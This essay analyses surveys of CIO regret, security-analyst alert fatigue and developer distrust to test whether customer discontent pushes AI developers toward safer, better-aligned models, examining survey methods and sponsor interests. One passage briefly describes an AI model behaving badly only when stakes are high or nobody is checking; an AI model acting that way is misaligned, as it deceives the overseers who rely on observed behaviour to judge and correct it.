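# What surveys of regret and fatigue among AI practitioners show about demand for safer AI

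## The argument from unhappy users to safer AI

Market pressure for AI safety is the influence paying customers may have on how carefully developers train, test and release AI models. Companies and public bodies now buy a lot of AI, and surveys from 2025 and 2026 found that many of the people who manage it are unhappy. In a survey commissioned by the IT services company Logicalis, 43% of chief information officers (CIOs, the executives who run an organisation's technology) often wished AI "had never been invented" (Knowles, *CIOs warn AI adoption is racing ahead of governance*, 2026). In the same survey, 94% said their organisation's appetite for AI had grown over the previous year.

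The two groups overlap heavily. Since 43% and 94% add up to 137%, at least 37% of respondents must have given both answers, so most of the CIOs who wished AI away worked for organisations that wanted more of it. Such discontent could lead an organisation to choose a safer model. It could also lead the organisation to drop a project, ignore the rules or pay another supplier for protection, which would give the model's developer little reason to change anything.

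### Who is unhappy, and who buys

Practitioners are anyone who buys, runs, secures or works daily with AI in an organisation, such as CIOs, security analysts and software developers. Some feel regret, meaning they wish, for whatever reason, that a past decision about AI had been different. Others feel fatigue, which is exhaustion from using, checking or governing AI tools. A person can feel one without the other, since a tool may exhaust an analyst who would still vote to renew the contract.

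Several other companies often stand between these people and the developer. The research firm Sacra describes the routes by which businesses reach Claude, Anthropic's family of models. A business can send requests straight to Anthropic through an API (an interface through which one program calls another) or use Claude through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Software firms can also build Claude into their own products, so an insurer that buys a help-desk system may get a model that nobody at the insurer picked.

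The developer receives money through all of these routes. Anthropic books as revenue the full amount that customers pay through its cloud partners, including the share the partners keep, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The reasons behind the spending are less likely to reach the developer. A security analyst who spends her evenings clearing an AI tool's false alarms probably did not choose to buy it, the director who approved the purchase may never use it, and both would complain first to the software vendor that billed them.

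### What it means to want a safer model

A safer model is one less likely to cause harm than a rival of similar capability, because of how its developer trained, tested or released it. Alignment is a narrower term that means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking.

Safety demand is the willingness to give up money, capability or convenience for a safer model. One way to isolate it is to offer a buyer two models that are equally good at every task the buyer cares about, one of them safer and 10% more expensive. Choosing the safer model shows some safety demand. A buyer who praises safety but chooses the cheaper model has what economists call a stated preference for safety, but no revealed preference, the kind that shows in choices. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told WIRED that "No one says, 'We want a less safe product'"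 (*Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*). The remark is hard to dispute, but it applies only when buyers give up nothing for safety.

Customers may have to give up time rather than money for safer AI. At Stanford in May 2026, Daniela Amodei said it is uncomfortable to tell customers who want a new model quickly that releasing it would be irresponsible until the necessary security patching is done, according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). Evidently, some of those customers minded the wait.

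An example with invented figures shows when the extra 10% is worth paying. Suppose the cheaper model costs an organisation $1 million a year and the safer one costs $1.1 million. A serious data leak would cost $3 million, and the safer model lowers the yearly chance of one from 6% to 2%. The expected saving is 4% of $3 million, or $120,000, which is more than the $100,000 premium, so the organisation has reason to choose the safer model even if it cares only about its own costs.

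Now suppose the safer model has no effect on leaks. Instead, it halves the annual chance that a criminal uses the organisation's AI system for an attack that does $500 million of damage to other people, from 0.1% to 0.05%. The expected benefit is $250,000, two and a half times the premium, but a buyer that counts only its own losses will still choose the cheaper model.

The leak is an example of the buyer's own risk, meaning harm to the organisation using the model. The attack is third-party risk, which is harm to people outside the sale, up to and including catastrophe. Courts, regulators and bad publicity can turn some third-party risk into the buyer's own by making the organisation pay, but an organisation cannot lose more than it owns. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that insurers,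 potentially even the whole industry together, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). A customer's software budget is unlikely to reflect a loss too big for the insurance industry.

### What a discontented organisation can do

An organisation with a grievance about AI risk can respond in at least six ways, which have very different effects on the developer whose model caused the trouble.

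| Response | What the organisation does | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a safer model | Moves its work to a model that it believes is safer | Loses revenue, unless the safer model is also its own |
| Buy add-on controls | Keeps the model and pays for monitoring software, a managed service or insurance | Keeps its revenue, while another supplier gains |
| Work around | Lets staff get the job done outside the approved tools or rules, knowingly or not | May lose or gain revenue, for reasons unconnected with safety |
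| Abandon | Ends one AI project, or gives up AI altogether | Loses revenue and may never learn why |
| Complain | Presses the developer to fix the fault | Keeps its revenue for now and learns what is wrong |
| Endure | Carries on as before | Notices nothing |

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman sorted such reactions into exit, where a dissatisfied customer leaves, and voice, where the customer presses the supplier to improve. He thought economists had studied exit and neglected voice. For instance, car buyers worried about dangerous vehicles could switch to another make, but they could also band together and press manufacturers to build safer cars.

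When a customer leaves, a developer sees revenue fall and has to guess whether the cause was price, speed, a merger or a leaked file. A complaint gives the reason. In a later paper, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled that he had treated leaving as generally requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty held the customer back, while complaining typically takes time, effort and perhaps money. But leaving is not always easy in business AI. According to Sync NI's *43% of Global CIOs wish AI had never been invented*, 59% of the CIOs in the Logicalis survey believed they relied too much on a single AI vendor for critical functions. If Hirschman was right that customers speak up more when they cannot easily leave, this reliance should produce more complaints, though customers may also just put up with the problems.

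Add-on controls fit neither of his headings well, because the customer keeps using the product, says nothing to the developer and pays someone else to make it tolerable.

Hirschman also saw that exit can leave a poor supplier no better than before. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about quality are the most likely to move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who would have pressed it to improve. Similarly, if cautious customers move to the most careful AI developer, careless developers could be left with the customers who do not mind the risk. The cautious customers would lower their own risk, but the careless developers' models would still be in use and endanger third parties.

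### The six premises

The market-pressure argument is that discontented customers will push AI developers to make safer models. For it to work, one particular path through all these possibilities has to be common. Its premises are:

1. Practitioners are discontented because of AI's risks, and not only because of its cost or disappointing results.
2. They respond by seeking a safer model.
3. They influence the purchase.
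4. They can tell which model is safer.
5. They will give up money, capability or convenience to have it.
6. What they pay for includes alignment, and the payment moves developers' investment.

Each of the six premises filters out some of the discontent. If four-fifths of it got through each one, about a quarter (0.8 to the sixth power, or 0.26) would reach developers as a reason to invest in alignment. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they probably depend on one another, since a CIO who cares enough to pay more will also look harder at test results. A quarter could be enough if it came from customers whose business developers need.

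### The case for the argument

Some developers do depend on such customers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from enterprise clients, and that more than 1,000 of them spend over $1 million a year on Claude. Buyers that large tend to have lawyers and security departments, and they can ask for contract terms that an individual subscriber cannot.

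Amodei made the seller's case in the WIRED article. She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' limits and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) with a carmaker's crash tests. Crash-test footage is alarming, but buyers may be more willing to buy the car if they learn that the maker improved it as a result. She argued that if companies choose AI the same way, the market partly regulates itself. Kahn (2025), Fortune's AI editor, broadly agreed in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, crediting the company's focus on safety with helping it to win over big business. However, Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim, and businesses also buy Claude to write code, so Anthropic's sales alone cannot show how much of its success is due to safety.

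The argument looks strongest where safety and usefulness coincide. Suppose a company leaves an AI agent to rewrite its billing software overnight. The agent is worth more if it does what the company intended without supervision, and that is very close to the definition of alignment. A buyer who wants only a dependable agent would pay for some alignment without any special interest in safety, and the premise about giving something up for safety would hardly matter. Competition should then push developers to supply that alignment. *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* points out that companies that fail to give customers what they want generally lose out to companies that do, although it assumes that developers can solve the technical problems of alignment.

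Other supporters also expect pressure from outside the customer base. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Want to win the AGI race?* argued early on that commercial incentives will drive alignment work. One reader who defended it in the discussion relied largely on the argument that governments, the media and perhaps industry standards would make it nearly impossible to release a very powerful unaligned model. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* also lists regulation as a reason for developers to accept an "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system aligned. It adds public awareness as another reason, with Volvo's reputation for safe cars as the precedent. These other pressures make safer models more likely, but they also make it harder to measure how much customers contribute.

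### The premises that look weakest

Unhappy practitioners might buy separate protection rather than seek a safer model, since that is easier. *Why AI safety should be for profit* predicts that AI safety will follow cybersecurity, where costly breaches gave rise to a large industry with firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Those firms mostly sell protection for systems that other companies built. *AI safety needs startups* similarly recommends commercial products at different layers of AI technology that do not have to wait for the leading developers to solve alignment. Spending on safety could therefore grow very large while little of it reached the companies that train the models.

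Telling which model is safer may be even harder. A buyer can find a failed task or a leak in its own records, but it can't learn from daily use that a model behaves badly only when the stakes are high or nobody is checking, which is the failure that alignment work aims to prevent. A critic of Aschenbrenner's essay similarly worried that developers who solve only the problems blocking a profitable release will probably mistake systems that appear safe for systems that are.

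Customers who pay to reduce their own risk may also get better data protection and fewer embarrassing answers without any additional work on alignment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents an economic model in which a provider may invest too little in preventing even everyday errors like these, as opposed to catastrophes, because it does not capture the full value of its safety work. Where a developer does invest more, customers may not be the cause. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1* (2026) states that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It would therefore have reasons to work on alignment even without customer demand.

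## What surveys of regret measure

Two surveys from around the end of 2025 bear most directly on the first premise, that AI's risks are a cause of practitioners' discontent. In the Logicalis survey, 43% of respondents often wished that AI had never been invented. In a Harris Poll survey for the software company Dataiku, 74% of CIOs regretted at least one major choice of AI vendor or platform. Neither survey's announcement breaks its figure down by reason, so readers have to estimate how much of the regret concerns safety, using the respondents' other answers and what buyers regret about ordinary software.

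### The wish that AI had never been invented

The market research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed 1,000 people for Logicalis at the end of 2025, across Europe, the Middle East, Africa, Asia-Pacific, the United States and South America. In its press release, Logicalis (2026) calls them CIOs, but the release's method note describes them as "Business and IT professionals" with some involvement in digital transformation and cloud computing, at organisations with more than 250 employees. Knowles adds that the organisations had no more than 5,000 employees and that most respondents took part in decisions about implementing AI. In *Aproveitando o poder da IA* (Logicalis, 2026), the Portuguese edition of the full report, 59% of respondents call themselves the final decision-maker on implementation. Many respondents therefore had power over AI, but some of the "CIOs" in the headlines may have been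 IT managers or heads of other departments.

The exact wording they agreed to is also unclear. Sync NI gives it as "often wish" and puts the share in the UK and Ireland at 38%. Enterprise Times' *Logicalis reports high AI adoption among UK CIOs* (2026) says the 38% wish AI away "given the challenges it presents". If the question included those words, it reminded respondents of AI's drawbacks just before they said how they felt about it. "Challenges" could also mean a tight budget, a shortage of skilled staff or an impatient chief executive. The Portuguese edition omits the item.

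The survey's other questions were more specific. Of the respondents, 51% thought adoption was moving too fast, and 62% had compromised on AI governance because of limited knowledge. Only 37% said their organisation had full visibility of the AI tools its staff were using, though a callout in the Portuguese edition gives the figure as 27%. Another question found that 57% believed employees were putting data at risk through AI tools. On security, 35% thought AI had weakened their organisation's ability to detect attacks, and 41% reported slower responses to incidents.

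Those are real complaints about risk, but most of them concern how the respondent's own organisation uses AI. Switching to a safer model would not give a company a list of its AI tools. The 62% is also a problem for the market-pressure argument, because these organisations chose to go ahead rather than keep to their governance standards. Logicalis attributes the 51% to momentum outrunning infrastructure, and denies that it signals resistance or scepticism.

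### Regret and leaving

If everyone answered both questions, the share who gave both answers is at least the sum of the two percentages minus 100, and at most the smaller of the two. On that assumption, at least 37% of respondents both expressed the wish and reported the growing appetite, which is at least 86% of those who expressed the wish.

This limits how often such regret could have led to exit, but it doesn't prove that regret had no effect. Only 6% of respondents reported no growth in appetite, and all of them may have been wishers. If so, the wish would be strongly linked to a lack of growth, even though appetite still grew at the great majority of wishers' organisations. Logicalis could show whether this link exists by publishing how the answers to the two questions overlap.

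"Appetite" is a vague term, and planned investment is a more concrete measure. According to the full report, 72% of organisations planned new investment in generative AI over the next 12 months, and 60% planned to invest in agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little human intervention. With these figures, the guaranteed overlap with the wishers falls to 15% for generative AI and 3% for agentic AI. Up to 28 of every 43 wishers could have worked for organisations that planned no new generative AI spending. But those organisations may still have been paying for the AI they already had, so planning no new spending would not count as leaving.

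The two answers also describe different things, a person's wish and an organisation's appetite. The organisation's board may be pushing for more AI whatever its technology staff feel. Concern about risk can even increase the appetite, since 38% of respondents named risk management and compliance as a driver of AI adoption.

Surveys of business software in general give a better idea of what regretful buyers do. Gartner Digital Markets, an online marketplace for software, found in an earlier survey of more than 3,400 buyers that 60% had regretted a purchase. Of the regretful buyers, 24% cancelled the contract and a third changed vendor. G2 Digital Markets' *The State of Software Buying in 2026* reports that in a successor survey in August 2025, 45% of 3,385 decision-makers regretted a software purchase from the past 18 months. Most of them had also had a disruption while installing new software,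 such as a failed integration or a long delay. In this disappointed group, 44% intended to switch to another vendor's product.

Yet the disappointed buyers were twice as likely as others to plan significantly higher spending on software. A third of them described their approach to AI as aggressive, compared with 17% of the buyers with neither regret nor disruption, and only 4% tended to avoid AI, compared with 9%. Regret was most common among the sort of customer least likely to give up on technology, perhaps because aggressive buyers make more mistakes. Those who left a product mostly looked for another.

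Buyers of AI may also find it hard to switch tools. When DataRobot's *2026 Unmet AI Needs* (2026) asked about barriers to changing the tools that organisations use to run AI agents, 47% said the alternative they wanted was too expensive, 39% cited long contracts and 37% said their vendor blocked them from moving their work elsewhere. DataRobot sells a rival platform, so it has an interest in reporting such complaints.

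Other organisations replace AI tools without regret. Tomas Kazragis, a vice-president of engineering at the marketing software company Omnisend, said his firm had replaced "quite a few AI tools" and saw this as a natural consequence of using new technology, according to *Regrets set in for CIOs who deployed AI too soon* (2026). A developer whose tool was replaced would have learned nothing about safety from losing the firm as a customer.

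### Three-quarters of CIOs regret a purchase

Dataiku's sample matches its headline better than Logicalis's does. Harris Poll surveyed 600 people with the title of CIO online between 11 December 2025 and 7 January 2026, all at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue or the regional equivalent. The method note in Dataiku's (2026) release names eight countries, but its figures for each country include 75 interviews in a ninth, Australia.

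The 74% are CIOs who regretted *at least one* major AI vendor or platform choice from the previous 18 months, so regret may be less widespread than the figure suggests. If a CIO made five such choices, with an independent 25% chance of regretting each, the chance of at least one regret would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. A result like Dataiku's could therefore come from CIOs who regretted only a quarter of their choices.

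The 45% in the software survey covers the same length of time, but the 29-point gap doesn't measure the extra regret that AI causes. The software survey included firms with as few as five employees, which probably make fewer large purchases. Regret over business technology was also common before surveys covered AI. In an older Gartner survey that covered only each organisation's largest technology purchase of the previous two years, 56% had a high degree of regret over it, according to APMdigest's *Gartner: Majority of Technology Purchases Come with High Degree of Regret*.

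Three other results from Dataiku's survey show how the regret appears at work. Of the CIOs surveyed, 62% said their chief executive had questioned their AI vendor or platform decisions at least once in the past year, and 29% had repeatedly had to justify AI outcomes they could not fully explain. In addition, 85% said that gaps in traceability or explainability had delayed or stopped AI projects before they reached production (use in real work).

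Chief executives gave similar answers in a Harris Poll survey of 900, reported in Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026). Of these, 67% said they had challenged such a decision in the past year. More were worried about investing too much amid competing vendors (65%) than too little (35%). They feared committing early to the wrong supplier, but 83% still planned to put AI agents into full production during 2026.

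### What the regret is about

Dataiku (2026) blames the regret on lock-in and cost, and reports that 40% of the CIOs said vendor lock-in or changes in model prices were having a major or devastating effect on their AI budget. By the overlap rule, between 14% and 40% of all CIOs both regretted a choice and reported such an effect. At least 34% regretted a choice without reporting one, so lock-in and price changes cannot explain all of the regret.

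Kurt Muehmel, Dataiku's head of AI strategy, gave an example of how lock-in produces regret. A company writes an agent's instructions and workflow in a form that works with only one provider. Another provider then releases a better model, and moving the work there is very expensive. His example isn't about safety, but a CIO who wanted to switch to a safer model would face the same problem.

Poor results and difficult installations account for much of the regret over ordinary software. Capterra's *Businesses With Disappointing Software Purchases Twice as Likely to Overspend* reports that 89% of the regretful buyers in its 3,385-person survey had an unexpected disruption during installation. An earlier Capterra survey in the UK asked about both regret and its reasons, as the AI surveys should have done. Jackson (2025) reported in *Most UK Software Buyers Regret Their Purchases Because of Hidden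 Costs* that 57% regretted a purchase. Of these, 34% blamed unforeseen costs, 30% excessive complexity, 30% trouble with training users and 29% incompatibility with their existing systems. None of these is a safety failure in the product, although AI may give buyers reasons for regret that ordinary software does not.

Some regret has little to do with the product. In Gartner's older survey, regret was highest among buyers who had not yet started to install their purchase. Gartner (2026) links regret in current AI purchases to buying teams whose members have conflicting aims or overrule one another. Teams with such conflict had seven times more purchase regret, and the most urgent cause of conflict was a hurried purchase outside the normal planning cycle, often urged by a board or chief executive.

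A 2025 survey by the software company Asana comes closest to showing what people regret about AI. Over half of the more than 550 technology decision-makers surveyed regretted introducing AI without training employees, CIO Dive (2025) reported. Nearly 30% said they had invested too quickly, a larger share than the year before. But 62% regretted not experimenting enough. For them, regret was a reason to use more AI, which would not be clear from a headline such as "CIOs regret AI decisions."

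Unexplained outputs are more closely related to safety. Traceability means being able to reconstruct which data and steps led to an output, and explainability means being able to say why the system produced it. If a bank cannot find out why its system refused a loan, it cannot be sure that the system applied the intended criteria or will apply them next time. This is part of the alignment problem. But the bank may fix its immediate difficulty with better record-keeping, a simpler model or a human who signs off each decision, without needing the developer to train a better-aligned model.

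The 85% also counts both projects that stopped and projects that ran late. In a separate Harris Poll survey of more than 800 senior data executives, Dataiku found that 52% had delayed or blocked agent deployments because of concerns about explainability. The two surveys asked different people about different systems, so differences in wording cannot explain the whole gap. Even so, the 52% figure is large, and it is safer to use because it is narrower.

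The Logicalis data offer some support for the premise on security. Some 76% of respondents were seriously concerned about unchecked AI. At least 19% of respondents both had this concern and wished AI away, which is at least 44% of those who wished it away. But when asked about particular threats, only 28% classed AI itself as a significant source of risk, slightly fewer than named phishing (30%) or malware and ransomware (33%). Anywhere from none to all of that 28% could be people who wished AI away.

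The surveys hardly cover harm to people outside the organisation, except where it might also hurt the company. In Dataiku's survey of chief executives, 79% were concerned about legal exposure from AI agents, and 57% warned that unexplained decisions could cause a crisis of trust or damage the brand. Muehmel said the number of CIOs who had to defend outcomes they did not understand made him "a little bit nervous being a member of society". No headline figure in either survey measures how many CIOs share that feeling.

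| Headline result | How much of it could concern the safety of the model |
|---|---|
| 43% often wish AI had never been invented (Logicalis) | Possibly a large part, but the reason is missing |
| 51% say adoption is too fast (Logicalis) | Some, alongside shortages of skills and infrastructure |
| 62% compromised on governance (Logicalis) | Little, since the failing is the buyer's own |
| 37% have full visibility of AI tools (Logicalis) | Little, since the gap is in the buyer's own records |
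| 74% regret a vendor or platform choice (Dataiku) | Some, after cost, lock-in and poor results |
| 62% faced a challenge from their chief executive (Dataiku) | Unclear, since the subject of the challenge is missing |
| 85% had projects delayed or stopped (Dataiku) | A large part if safety includes explainability, much less if it means alignment alone |

The surveys therefore support only a weak form of the first premise. A sizeable minority of dissatisfied practitioners worry about AI's risks, mostly to their own organisation. But the surveys cannot show that those risks caused the regret, and cost and disappointing results would have been enough to cause it for many buyers.

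### Why the numbers are hard to trust

Many of the published results read as if respondents were asked to agree or disagree with a statement. People tend to agree with such statements, particularly when they are in a hurry and the statement sounds reasonable. Few technology managers would deny that unchecked AI is a serious concern, since "unchecked" already implies that something is wrong. This may partly explain why 76% expressed that concern while only 28% classed AI as a significant source of risk.

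Respondents can also agree with these statements without giving anything up. A CIO can wish AI would go away without cancelling a contract, and can regret choosing a vendor without saying how much a better one would be worth. Neither survey's headline questions put a price on safety or made respondents choose between safety and something else they wanted, so these questions measure mood rather than demand for safety.

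Neither release gives a response rate or explains how the research firm recruited its respondents. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the 43% would be within about three percentage points of the true figure. That margin does not account for the possibility that people with strong feelings about AI were more willing to take part, or that the senior executives who sign the largest contracts were too busy to answer.

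The sponsors of these surveys sell remedies for the problems they report. Logicalis sells managed services. Its March release moves from the failings of AI governance to the 94% of respondents who plan to use managed service providers, and in an April release on the same survey, Logicalis (2026) advised CIOs to have "trusted partnerships built into every AI initiative from the start". Dataiku sells a platform for running AI from many vendors, and its article on vendor regret recommends systems that a company can change without starting again. These interests matter even if the research firms did nothing improper, because a sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline.

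Marketing can also overstate survey results. In the full Logicalis report, 62% of respondents worldwide lacked strong confidence that their AI investments had produced measurable business value. On its page for the UK and Ireland, Logicalis (2026) says that 66% of CIOs there "have yet to realise any measurable business value from AI". If the regional figure comes from the same question, Logicalis has counted respondents who were only fairly confident of a return as having had none.

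Even so, sponsors with different products have found similar problems. Only 37% of Logicalis's respondents had full visibility of the AI tools in use, and only 25% of Dataiku's CIOs could see all their working AI agents in real time. Logicalis, Dataiku and DataRobot all found many organisations uneasy about their dependence on particular vendors. One sponsor's slanted question can't explain a pattern that appears across several surveys. Changes in the answers to a repeated question are also informative, because a constant bias cancels out. In Dataiku's surveys, chief executives' confidence in deploying AI agents at scale fell from 41% to 31% in a year, while the share who had delayed AI projects because of uncertain regulation rose from 37% to 51%.

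This agreement is good evidence that organisations struggle to control AI. But the surveys are less independent of each other than they look, because all these sponsors profit from customers who want AI and doubt they can manage it alone. The sponsors would gain little by asking whether customers want a safer model from the developer. The lack of a clear answer to that question may therefore reflect what the sponsors sell, and does not prove that practitioners do not care.

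### Asking what buyers would give up

Asking CIOs how much extra they would pay for safety would introduce hypothetical bias, which is people's tendency to overstate what they would pay when no money is at stake. Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, compared hypothetical and actual payments across 28 studies and found a median ratio of 1.35, with some ratios far higher. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies and found an average overstatement of 21%. On those figures, a buyer who promised to pay 10% more for a safer model would pay about 7% or 8% more. Most of this research concerns individuals spending small sums, so the error could be larger or smaller for a company whose finance department must approve the purchase.

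One improvement is to make respondents choose between complete products. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used this method, a discrete choice experiment, to study which ethical principles people prefer in AI systems. Researchers show each person a series of options that differ in several features, and infer from the choices how much weight each feature carries. The underlying theory assumes that people choose the option with the highest utility, or value to them. For two equally capable models, this can be written as

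utility = (*a* × safety) − (*b* × price) + a random part,

where *a* and *b* are the weights that the researchers estimate. Dividing *a* by *b* gives the price increase that exactly offsets a one-unit gain in safety. Suppose halving a risk adds 0.6 to utility and each 1% on the price takes away 0.1. A typical buyer would then accept a premium of up to 6%. In the standard version of the model, half of buyers would choose the safer product at that premium, and about 40% would still choose it at 10%.

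Forced-choice questions stop people from agreeing that everything matters, but respondents still aren't spending real money. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* presents these questions as more reliable than other ways of asking about preferences, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods of this kind overstated what people actually paid by more than direct questions did.

*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, used a bidding method that gives people a reason to be honest about what they would pay. Participants talked to four AI assistants and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random and compared the bid with a cost price that the bid could not influence. Under the usual rules of this method, someone who bids $8 for an assistant with a cost price of $3 gets it for $3, while someone who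 bids $3 when the cost price is $4 pays nothing and gets nothing. The best strategy is to bid honestly, because a bid that is too high risks paying more than the assistant is worth to the bidder, and one that is too low risks missing an assistant they would have bought at that price.

A survey of organisations could combine the forced choice with a real purchase if a developer agreed to sell two versions of a model. The researchers would vary the premium at random to see how quickly demand falls as the price rises. They would also describe a data leak at the buyer's own organisation to half of the respondents, and an attack on outsiders to the other half, since a buyer might pay well to prevent the leak and nothing to prevent the attack. The respondents would need authority to spend the money. For those in the second half, the item could read:

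> Your organisation is about to renew its contract for the AI model it uses most. The supplier offers two versions, with the same speed, contract terms and data protection. Both did equally well in your own tests. Version A costs what you pay now. Version B costs [2, 5, 10 or 25]% more, and independent testers found it half as likely to help a criminal attack people outside your organisation. Your answer commits your organisation to one month's use at the price shown. Which do you choose?
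>
> - Version A
> - Version B
> - Version A, with the price difference spent on a separate monitoring product
> - Neither version

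## Fatigue and distrust among daily users

The executives in the regret surveys mostly deal with AI through contracts, budgets and board meetings, while security analysts and software developers work with it all day. Many of these daily users are tired of checking its output and unwilling to rely on it unchecked, yet they use it more every year. Whether their discontent supports the market-pressure argument depends on what would relieve it. A safer model might, but so might a tool with fewer false alarms or a manager who lets them check less.

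### Fatigue, regret, distrust and burnout

Distrust means doubting that an AI tool will get things right without supervision. Burnout is long-lasting work stress that leaves people exhausted, negative about their jobs and less effective, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

Regret, fatigue and distrust can each occur without the others. A CIO who signed a long contract a month before a better model came out may regret it without having used the tool enough to tire of it. A developer who expects AI to make mistakes, and so uses it only for throwaway scripts, can distrust it without feeling fatigue or regret. A network administrator can burn out from years of night calls at a firm that doesn't use AI.

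Fatigue can also occur without distrust. A finance director told researchers about going back and forth with AI on a piece of work for so long that "I couldn't even comprehend if what I had created even made sense", and had to come back to it the next day. Axios reports that the people most at risk were early adopters and those most excited about AI, who had no obvious reason to distrust it.

### Security fatigue and alert fatigue

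Researchers studied this kind of weariness long before AI agents. Security fatigue is a weariness or reluctance to deal with computer security. NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* describes how researchers at the US standards agency noticed it in interviews with ordinary computer users. According to the Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches*, the interviews dated from 2011, and fatigue came up in 25 of the 40, although the original study did not specifically address it. Nobody prompted these people to complain, as an agree-or-disagree survey might, but 40 interviews cannot show how common the feeling is.

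The researchers found that weariness could lead people to avoid decisions, take the easiest option and break security rules. Some users thought that protecting their data was a job for their bank, their online shop or someone with more experience. NIST also warned that businesses lose customers who are tired of security measures, for instance when a shopper abandons a purchase because they can't face creating yet another account. The researchers recommended giving users fewer security decisions, making the right choice simple and designing systems consistently, none of which requires tired users to look for safer products.

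Alert fatigue affects security analysts, who see so many warnings, most of them false, that they stop taking each one seriously. Suppose a company's systems record 10,000 events a day, of which 10 are attacks. A detector that flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless events will raise 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so an analyst who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 90% of the time.

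AI can make this better or worse. A tool that examines five times as many similar events with the same accuracy produces five times as many false alarms. One that cuts the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.2% leaves only about 20 a day. *CISOs cautious as agentic AI adoption in security lags* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of 650 chief information security officers for the software company Splunk, in which 92% said AI enabled their teams to review more events. Almost all (98%) cited high alert volumes as a source of stress, while 94% cited false alerts and 79% cited tool fatigue. Many were responding by combining their security data in a single view.

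### What security staff say about AI

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, surveys them about AI each year. The 536 respondents in 2026 came only from organisations that were using AI or planning to. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that the share actively using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, while the share reporting significant shortcomings in AI threat detection or response rose from 45% to 63%. The main complaints were false positives and alert fatigue, failure to recognise new threats, and hallucination, meaning confident but wrong output.

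Whether AI users became unhappier depends on who answered the question about shortcomings. If the percentages cover the whole sample, and only active users could report shortcomings, the share of users reporting them fell from 90% (45 out of 50) to 81% (63 out of 78). If only users answered the question, that share rose by 18 points. Bromiley's term "practitioners" could refer to the whole sample or only to users.

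SANS also asked how many times in the past 12 months an AI security tool had given guidance that "led your team in the wrong direction". 32% of respondents said never and 65% said at least once, including 22% who said more than ten times. This is a better question than whether AI has "shortcomings", because it is about events. However, the survey question doesn't cover how often the tools gave good guidance. For example, a tool that misled a team 20 times in 10,000 uses is much better than one that misled a team five times in 50.

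Two-thirds of respondents said AI had affected their job satisfaction, mostly for the better, and 70% of those affected felt a greater sense of accomplishment from making it work. Even so, 48% had mixed feelings about depending on automated systems.

Sapio Research surveyed 1,000 cybersecurity professionals for Exabeam, which sells software for security operations. Among executives, 71% believed AI had significantly improved productivity across their security teams (Exabeam, 2025), but only 22% of analysts agreed (Digitalisation World, *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners*). Only 10% of analysts trusted AI to act on its own, compared with 29% of teams overall. One respondent, quoted by Exabeam, explained that "we just don't trust it to work reliably without us watching it".

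Some of the gap may arise because Sapio compared executives as a group with analysts as a group, and the two groups may have worked at different firms or in different places. The share of organisations reporting productivity gains ranged from 44% in North America to 81% in a region that includes India and the Middle East, so a different regional mix could have widened or narrowed the gap. Exabeam also had a commercial interest in the remedy it proposed. Its chief AI officer, Steve Wilson, said analysts were stuck with tools that "constantly need tuning and supervision", and recommended agentic AI.

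Exabeam has not published a comparable figure for 2026. For Exabeam's *From Adoption to Accountability*, Sapio surveyed 750 IT decision-makers in December 2025 but no separate group of analysts, so the survey can't show whether the gap has closed. AI and automation were the decision-makers' top reason for changing security budgets, at 44%, but 44% would also cut AI platforms first if they had to reduce spending by a tenth. About a third found AI the hardest investment to justify. Their difficulty was proving its value to the board, which has little to do with whether the model is safe.

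Analysts who distrust AI's output do not necessarily worry more about its wider risks. Rapid7's *AI Is Working in the SOC* (2026) reports a survey of 500 security professionals by the research firm Omdia, in which executives were 1.6 times more likely than practitioners to be highly concerned about AI governance.

### Developers trust what they can check

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked developers about AI tools since 2023. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using them rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses, and 62% of those who answered the question had a favourable attitude to AI tools. When asked about the tools' output, 48% said they trusted it when they could easily verify it, 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 12%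 did not trust it for most work tasks. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions.

Stack Overflow changed the answer options for its trust question between 2025 and 2026, which complicates the rise it reports from 31% to more than 87%, a figure that counts every answer that includes some trust. A developer who checks every line could have counted as distrustful in 2025 and as trusting in 2026 without changing her mind. Fewer than half of the respondents answered the trust question, and Our World in Data points out that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. The survey could therefore easily miss developers who now take all their questions to AI, and who may trust it most.

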